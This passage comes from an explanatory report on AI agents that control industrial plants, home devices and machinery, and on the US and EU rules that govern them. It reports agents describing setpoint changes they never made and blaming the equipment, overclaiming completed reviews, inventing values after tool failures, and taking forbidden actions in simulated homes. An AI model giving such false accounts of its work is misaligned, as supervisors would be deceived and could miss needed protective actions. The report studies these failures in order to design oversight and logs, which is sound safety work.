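3°C × 0.2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17°C

That is little more than half of the 0.3°C needed for success. Something else probably contributed, such as the chamber already warming when the run began. The two unsuccessful runs started with a chamber still warm from daytime experiments, which would have made the agent's task harder. Without comparison runs in which nobody changed anything, it is hard to tell how much of the warming the agents caused.

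### Reports of changes that never happened

The agents' written accounts were much less reliable than their control of the plant. Joo and Kim checked the factual claims in each reply against the prompt and tool outputs from the same turn. In each GLM-5.2 run, 24 to 68 percent of the claims were unsupported, compared with 4 to 19 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, which took readings from the plant in every turn.

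An unsupported claim may still be true, because the agent may have carried it over correctly from an earlier turn. The comparison between the models is also rough, because GPT-5.6-sol worked only on the dew-point task and was one of the two AI judges that scored the claims. The other judge, a Claude model, produced very similar shares from run to run, so favoritism probably explains little of the gap.

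In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported actions it had not taken. In one temperature run, GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its replies during that time described five setpoint changes. Four of those descriptions included a value supposedly read back from the plant. Twice the agent saw that the setpoint had not changed and attributed the difference to the plant.

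A supervisor who read only those replies would have thought a diligent operator was struggling with faulty equipment, and would probably have sent a technician to check the heaters, which were fine. The harm would be worse if the missing change were a protective one, such as turning down the heat in a vessel. In Leveson's scheme, that is a needed command that nobody gives, and the false report would also remove the supervisor's reason to give it.

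If an agent reports a change but never sends the command, the software layer has nothing to block, and someone has to check its log to notice the gap. Joo and Kim conclude that the log, rather than the agent's account, should be the record of what was done. A plant could also have ordinary software compare the two and raise an alarm whenever a reply mentions a change that isn't in the log.

Prompting reduced unsupported claims somewhat. In two runs, the researchers put current readings in each prompt and asked again whenever the agent answered without using a tool. In those runs, 31 to 38 percent of claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 percent in similar runs without these changes. The two runs were also shorter, which may have contributed to the difference.

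False accounts are common in office work too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and checked their final reports against records of which files they had opened. GPT-5.6-sol skipped at least one file in 59 of 100 reviews and gave a misleading report in 56 of those, either claiming the review was complete or not mentioning the gap. GLM-5.3, a newer version of the Korean study's open model, skipped files in 60 reviews and gave a misleading report in 39. This reverses the ranking in the Korean runs, so a plant owner shouldn't assume that GPT-5.6-sol is the more truthful model in general.

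*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies a narrower case, where a tool fails to return a value. Agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that told them how to report a failure cut the rate to about a tenth. The same instruction might not have helped in the Korean temperature run, where the agent had not sent a command that could fail.

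The log needs testing as well. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to a machine that coats glass with extremely thin layers of metal and carbon. The control software accepted one wrongly formatted command, discarded it and logged nothing, so the agent treated a power supply as on when it was off. An abort command also returned long before the machine finished its shutdown, which took about 30 seconds. Penkov and colleagues recommend that an agent read the state of the equipment after every command.

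### Permitted commands that are still wrong

Fixed limits can stop an agent from setting 16 bar in a vessel built for 12 bar, but not from setting 7 bar when conditions at the time call for a different pressure.

At the Korean plant, for example, a humidity setpoint of 7 percent is within the permitted range but could ruin moisture-sensitive material that another research group has left in the chamber. The third check might not prevent this, because it detects recent changes to the plant's settings, and someone can put samples in a chamber without changing any.

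The coating machine is a real example. Its safety layer controls what the agent may do but contains no model of how the coating forms. The agent wrote a recipe from the calibration data it had received, and the machine ran it. The thickness of each repeating pair of layers was 20 percent off, which made the mirror useless. Once the agent had measurements of the results, the error fell to 2.26 percent and then to 0.79 percent. On a machine where a wrong thickness could hurt someone, the first run could do so before the agent had any measurements to correct the recipe.

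Two permitted changes can also be harmless separately but harmful together. In an invented example, an agent controlling a 22°C office may set the supply air between 12 and 16°C and the humidity between 40 and 60 percent. The air vents are about as cold as the air flowing through them, so water condenses on them at 12°C and 60 percent humidity, but not at 12°C and 40 percent or at 16°C and 60 percent.

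| | Humidity at 40 percent (dew point 7.8°C) | Humidity at 60 percent (dew point 13.9°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply air at 16°C | Vents stay dry | Vents stay dry |
| Supply air at 12°C | Vents stay dry | Water condenses on the vents and drips |

A layer that checks one setpoint at a time would accept both changes. An engineer could add a rule that keeps the supply air above the dew point, but would have to think of the problem first. Simulating each action in advance, as in the OperAItor tests, can reveal harmful combinations that nobody listed, if the simulation includes the relevant physics. In each of the Korean runs, the agent could adjust only one setpoint, which avoided the problem. That is a sensible way to start, but it rules out many tasks an owner might want an agent to do.

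Better knowledge of the plant makes such errors less likely. Before the live runs, Joo and Kim tested four open-weight models on nine tasks built from the plant's records, some of them real incidents. Each task contained something easy to misread, such as a humidity sensor whose label suggests the wrong location. Given only the names and units of the measurements, the models avoided the main misreading in about 60 percent of trials. Adding a written description of the plant to the prompt raised this to 80 percent, though the gain came mostly from tasks whose answer was in the description.

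Letting the agents search for this knowledge worked much less well. The operators' journal recorded lessons from past incidents, but the agents searched it in only 4 of 80 trials. An owner who wants an agent to take into account that a "normal" status flag once hid a fault should say so in the prompt.

### Smoke alarms and stoves in a simulated home

A household agent faces the same difficulty, because a permitted command, such as switching off a stove, can be right or wrong. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated house with sensors, cameras, a stove, a water main, locks and a robot. Six models attempted 20 tasks twice each. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 12 of the 20 tasks each time.

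Four tasks begin with the same smoke alarm, caused by a pan about to ignite, a pan already burning, ordinary cooking or a faulty sensor. Three others begin with a leak alarm, caused by a real leak, a spilled watering can or a faulty sensor. The table shows how often each model switched off the stove or the water main.

| Model | Real hazards (of 6) | Harmless causes or faulty sensors (of 8) | Median time from alarm to action, in simulated seconds |
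|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 1 | 16.9 |

The two GPT-6 models acted every time, whatever the cause, so their perfect record on real hazards is no evidence that they recognized a hazard. Together with the Gemini model, they issued 40 such commands, 39 of them before looking at any camera images, while Claude, Qwen and Gemma always looked at an image first.

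The models had time to check a camera before acting, since the overheating pan ignites 170 seconds after the alarm and the models that checked usually acted within 25 seconds. But those figures leave out computing time, because the simulation paused while the models computed. Qwen's median computing time before it intervened was 89 seconds. A delay that long would leave almost no time to stop a leak of 40 liters a minute, which reaches the test's limit of 60 liters in 90 seconds.

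Switching off a stove before checking it is arguably a good policy, because it spoils a meal at worst, whereas a missed fire can kill. ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring counts both the early switch-off and the missed fire as failures. Some models also called the emergency services to a pan that was only overheating, which is harder to defend. Of the 122 failed attempts, 42 included a forbidden action and 16 lacked a required intervention.

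By contrast, Gemma took no forbidden action in its 40 main runs. But across all its tests in that house, it called the emergency services in only one of the 20 cases that required it, and it never shut off the water main during the real leak. It was also less restrained under other conditions. Without the camera images, it interrupted a resident's cooking and shut off the water after a spill. In ten other simulated homes, it took a forbidden action in 15 of 174 attempts, and its success rate was 42 percent, compared with 60 percent on the matching tasks in the main house.

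A fixed rule could require a recent camera image before the agent shuts anything off. That would slow down the models that act too quickly, but it wouldn't guarantee a better decision. GPT-6 Astra once photographed the tipped watering can and still shut off the water main.

Asking a model about a danger is a poor test of how it will act. In *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), twelve models controlled a simulated robot arm in scenes where following the instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave door with a cat in the way. Ten of the twelve called more than 87 percent of the instructions risky when asked, but only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70 percent of episodes when controlling the arm. GPT-6 Luna recognized 96 percent of the risks but caused harm in 63 percent of episodes.

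*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar gap, but only in open-weight models. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent when the models chatted about an imagined robot to 47 percent when they controlled a simulated arm. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at most 10 percent of Alt's episodes but caused harm in 39 percent of those that Chang and colleagues ran. The two studies used different scenes and prompts, so neither figure is a safe basis for predicting how the model will act in a particular kitchen.

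### Four years on one distillation column

AI controllers trained by reinforcement learning have a much longer record on real equipment than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and learns which ones earn the best score. Yokogawa (2023), in a joint statement with ENEOS Materials, announced the formal adoption of such a controller at a Japanese chemical plant, where it runs a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber.

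Operators at an ENEOS chemical plant used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the team first trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. The controller began adjusting the valves directly only after this period, within fixed limits and with all existing alarms and interlocks active. Operators can switch it off at any time.

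In early 2022 the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or substandard product. Yokogawa reports that it then ran through almost another year of testing and used 40 percent less steam than manual control. By the time of Control Global's 2026 article, it had operated for more than four years without problems attributed to the model. That total must include the field tests, since formal adoption came in March 2023.

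All of this information comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the article. No independent audit appears to be public. Still, the basic claim is credible because ENEOS Materials would lose money every day if the controller regularly spoiled the product.

| | ENEOS controller | Agent at the Korean plant |
|---|---|---|
| What it can try to change | Two valves | Any setpoint it can name |
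| Goal | Fixed during training | Stated in words for each run |
| Preparation | A simulator of this column, then six months of human review | A description of the plant, or tools to look it up |
| Live record | More than four years | 14 runs |
| How people learn what it did | From the control system | From the control system, or from the agent's own account |

The ENEOS controller's record is meaningful because the same model keeps doing the same narrow job, even after maintenance changes the plant. If the controller acts as often as the operators did, it makes 96 decisions a day, or about 140,000 in four years. At that rate, it takes less than a year to make the 30,000 or so changes needed to test for an error rate below 1 in 10,000. For a language-model agent whose goal and version keep changing, the count would have to restart after each change. Even for the ENEOS controller, the lack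 of reported problems doesn't prove that it made no errors, since the fixed limits may have caught some.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The company also chose a task that conventional controllers had failed to handle and kept those controllers wherever they already worked well. By that standard, the Korean dew-point task is a weak case for an agent. Once someone knows that the humidity setpoint is the one to adjust, a simple control loop can raise and lower it, and the loop won't report changes it never made. An agent is more useful earlier, when someone states a goal in ordinary words and needs to find which of several dozen settings will achieve it.

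## Official rules for AI in industrial control and machinery

An owner who wants to connect an agent to a plant has plenty of official advice but few binding rules written for agents. CISA and ASD's ACSC published the main guidance on December 3, 2025, together with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The European Union has binding rules for machinery, but its detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines may not apply until August 2028.

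### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing law. For example, American plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must still follow federal workplace rules on managing changes to equipment and procedures, whether or not AI is involved.

Under the agencies' four principles, owners should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, consider whether AI suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

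The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can be unreliable and produce plausible but false information. How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. The agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety, but they give two definitions of it. The IEC 61508 definition concerns protection systems that have to work correctly. The definition from NIST, the US standards institute, covers freedom from any condition that can cause death, injury or damage.

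Under the narrower definition of a safety decision, the agencies' statement rules out an agent that handles the pressure alarm on a heated vessel, but does not rule out one that picks the pressure setpoint. Under the wider definition, choosing a pressure that could burst the vessel is also a safety decision. The narrower definition seems more likely, because elsewhere the agencies ask owners to limit AI's active control of equipment rather than ban it.

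| The agencies' advice | At the heated vessel (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Check first whether established technology is enough | An ordinary controller already holds 6 bar |
| Keep language models out of safety decisions | A separate SIS cuts the heat at 10 bar |
| Limit active control without a person in the loop | The agent proposes 6.5 bar and an operator enters it |
| Push data out of the plant, with no standing access into it | The plant sends out a copy of its readings every minute |
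| Test on non-production systems first | The agent works on a simulator, then on a spare controller with real hardware |
| Keep a fallback to conventional automation or manual control | The controller returns to 6 bar if the agent fails |

If a plant follows the agencies' advice on data, an agent outside it receives only copies of readings, so a person or other software has to bring the agent's requests in. An operator can type them in, or the agent could leave them in a store outside the control network for ordinary software inside the plant to fetch, check and apply. The agencies recommend such intermediate stores for data that leaves the plant, and an owner could use the same design for requests.

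The agencies accept testing on virtual controllers where physical effects don't need modeling, but an agent that changes pressures or moves parts has effects that do need it. For example, a virtual controller with no gripper attached would not have revealed that a lift starts before the gripper has closed.

The agencies also want the log to record an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Olympic Pipe Line's log could not distinguish users this way because they shared a login.

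### How well people supervise automation

The agencies see people as the main safeguard but also describe how that safeguard can fail. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may miss the same problems it does, and may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

They cite no measurements for these warnings, but psychologists have studied the problem for decades. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system did a third, which was to monitor engine gauges for faults. People were much worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. They did well when watching the gauges was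 their only task. A control room operator who approves an agent's requests between telephone calls is dividing attention between tasks, as people did in the harder version of the experiment.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator supervising it was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

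An agent that rarely makes dangerous requests is harder to supervise. Suppose an agent requests 10 changes a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier calculation for the heated vessel. An approver would then see a dangerous request about once every 2.7 years, after thousands of good ones, and few people would still read each request carefully by then.

An owner can measure how often an approver misses wrong requests by planting some that ordinary software will block even if the approver accepts them. If the owner plants one a week and the approver refuses all 50 in a year, the approver probably misses fewer than about 6 percent of such requests (at 95 percent confidence). This estimate applies to real errors only if they are no harder to spot than the planted ones. The tests also give the approver a reason to keep reading the requests.

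False alarms also make workers less attentive. The agencies advise owners to compare the false alarms they expect with how often real faults occur. Suppose a tool checks 200 pumps every week in a plant where one pump develops a fault every ten weeks. If the tool catches every fault and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy pumps, it produces about 20 false warnings for each true one. A mechanic who has opened up a dozen healthy pumps may well ignore the next warning.

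The agencies suggest asking for AI outputs that explain how the system reached a decision, but they say it is an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for OT. Because agents in the Korean runs described changes they had never made, an approver should at least get the current readings directly from the control system.

Approval also takes time, and some processes can't wait long. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest involving a person under predefined conditions, such as when a reading crosses a threshold. At the heated vessel, the agent could move the setpoint between 5.5 and 6.5 bar by itself and need an operator's approval up to 7 bar, while ordinary software would refuse anything higher. The operator would then review a few unusual requests instead of ten routine ones a day, which is a better use of their time as long as the 7 bar limit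 doesn't depend on them.

The fallback to manual control has the same weakness, because it works only if the operators can still run the plant. To keep them in practice, an owner could switch the agent off for one shift a month and have them run the plant themselves.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

New machinery in the EU must meet *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, from January 20, 2027, according to a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023). The regulation replaces a directive that has applied since 2009. It covers most equipment with powered moving parts, from a single pump to a production line, but excludes road vehicles, such as the Jeep and Cruise's taxi, and most household appliances.

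Under the Regulation, a safety component can consist entirely of software. A component qualifies only if it serves a protective function, its failure would endanger people, and its maker sells it separately from the machine. A camera system that stops a press when a hand comes near would qualify.

Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess six higher-risk categories. According to a European Parliament summary, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another covers similar systems built into a machine.

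Annex III of the Regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behavior to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to let people correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure that this data remains available for a year. The limit on task and space resembles the fixed range of setpoints at the Korean plant.

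The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the testing company Intertek (2025) reports considerable debate about what it means. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or any system whose behavior comes from training, including a language model with fixed parameters. Intertek considers the term much broader than many technologists would assume.

The wider reading makes more sense for a safety function. A trained camera system can fail to recognize a gloved hand whether or not it keeps learning, and an independent assessor might notice that the training data includes no gloves. The European Commission is preparing an official guide to the Regulation. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, draft chapters dated October 18, 2026 are available, and the full guide was due by the end of the year.

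### The AI Act after the changes of 2026

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, check training data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if product law requires an independent assessment of that product.

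The EU has since postponed these duties and changed how they apply to machinery. The Commission proposed the changes on November 19, 2025, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The European Parliament approved an amended version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since July 27, 2026. It justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

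| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as lifts and toys; the latest date for new AI requirements in machinery law |
| August 2, 2030 | The deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

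Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers can show compliance using standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

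For up to 18 months, a new machine with AI may have to meet the Machinery Regulation alone. That regulation already requires an independent assessment of a trained safety component if "self-evolving" covers it, which makes the gap smaller for those components. A more lasting gap may concern plant owners. The AI Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it and to monitor how it works. The duties that the Commission must carry over to machinery include design, quality management, logs, monitoring by the maker and incident reports, but not these duties of the user. Owners will have to look to workplace safety law for them.

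The 2026 law also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The law's introduction states that performance optimization, automation and convenience are not safety functions. These examples show how the two laws might apply to a press:

| AI system | Machinery Regulation: safety component | AI Act: safety component |
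|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops the press when it sees a hand | Yes, if sold separately | Yes |
| Agent that sets the speed of the press | No, because it has no protective purpose | Disputable |
| Model that forecasts maintenance | No | Probably not |

The agent in the middle row is the most tempting kind to build with this technology. Its maker can argue that it only optimizes performance, but an authority could reasonably answer that a wrong speed could injure someone and that this is enough. The maker's argument is stronger if a separate protective system reliably stops the press in time. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) set out a general method for classifying AI in products rather than a complete list, but they predate the change in the definition.

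The AI Act itself covers waterworks and energy suppliers that use AI as a safety component in running the supply. Under a transitional rule, a vendor that lawfully sells one unit of such a system before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same design afterward without meeting the new duties, until it changes the design significantly. Replacing the language model inside an agent looks like a significant change, but a vendor could argue otherwise. This exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include many municipal waterworks.

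### The American incident practices of October 2026

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that act outside their instructions. The document is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies write that it may also apply to those that deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments.

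The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. One of their examples, given in a footnote, is an agent that manipulates physical actuators in unauthorized ways. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one.

Many of the errors that matter in a plant fall outside this definition. In the OperAItor tests, the agent that drained a leaking drum faster used a permitted command, so this would not count as a control incident. An agent's failure to close a valve would not count either. An owner who adopts the practices should also record authorized actions that made the process less safe.

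Several of the practices apply well to industrial control. The agencies advise developers to give an agent only the access it needs and to state the limits of its task clearly in its instructions. The Korean researchers limited the agent's access but did not clearly state the task's limits. The agencies also advise against using AI to probe for weaknesses where an action outside the agreed scope could harm critical systems. For a plant, that means running these tests on a simulator.

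Stopping an agent halfway through a plant start-up could leave the heat on and the cooling valve shut, whereas stopping one on a disposable virtual machine loses one run at worst. The plant owner's stop button therefore has to end the agent's session and either hand the process to conventional control or bring it to a safe state. Staff also need to check the valves and temperatures before anyone restarts the agent.

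The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Voluntary notice is weak protection for people who live next to a plant, because they may need a warning within minutes.

### Plant owner, equipment maker and model developer

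A plant owner may run one company's machine with an agent built on another company's model. The owner decides what the agent can access, the equipment maker designs the machine's limits, and the model developer can change how the agent behaves. None of the three can easily check the others' work.

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. That principle doesn't identify which people are responsible, and the agencies advise owners to agree on this with every supplier in advance. A contract should require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products and report any sign that it can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It should also specify when the owner can switch off AI features. The agencies suggest asking whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier.

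European machinery law puts most duties on the manufacturer. A plant owner becomes a manufacturer when it builds a machine for its own use or makes a "substantial modification" to an existing one. A modification, even a purely digital one, is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain further protection, such as a guard that involves changing the machine's safety controls.

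Suppose a packaging machine stops within 0.3 seconds when someone crosses a light beam 0.6 meters from its moving parts. A person reaching in at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.48 meters in that time, so the machine stops before the hand arrives. The owner then connects an AI agent that runs the machine faster, which then takes 0.5 seconds to stop. In that time the hand can travel 0.8 meters, so it reaches the parts while they are still moving.

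| Arrangement (illustrative) | Who has the manufacturer's duties |
|---|---|
| The equipment maker sells the machine with the agent built in | The equipment maker |
| The owner adds an agent that stays within the speeds the maker approved | Still the equipment maker |
| The owner adds an agent that needs higher speeds, and so a new guard wired into the safety controls | The owner, for the modification and whatever it affects |
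| The developer replaces the hosted model, and the agent starts choosing higher speeds | Unclear |

In the last case, the owner changed nothing, the equipment maker may not have known about the model, and the developer never sold a machine. A speed limit in the machine's own controls would prevent the injury whoever is responsible. A contract that requires the model version to stay the same would also help.

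Under the AI Act, an owner of waterworks or other infrastructure who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original developer must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out such use. The 2026 law adds fines for failing to meet these obligations. Developers therefore have a strong reason to exclude safety uses in their terms. An owner who ignores the exclusion could have all the duties but little of the information needed to fulfill them.

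A separate new EU directive on product liability covers compensation after an injury. It treats software as a product, so an injured person may have a claim against a software maker as well as the maker of the machine. Member states were due to apply it to products sold after December 9, 2026. The injured person's employer still has its workplace duties.

The plant owner should make the final decision on whether an agent gets write access, because only the owner knows what else is connected to the machine and who works beside it. But the owner can't learn a model's weaknesses from a contract, so the developer has to report known errors and upcoming changes. The equipment maker has to state which settings are safe. If either refuses, the owner can still use the agent to read data and advise the operators.
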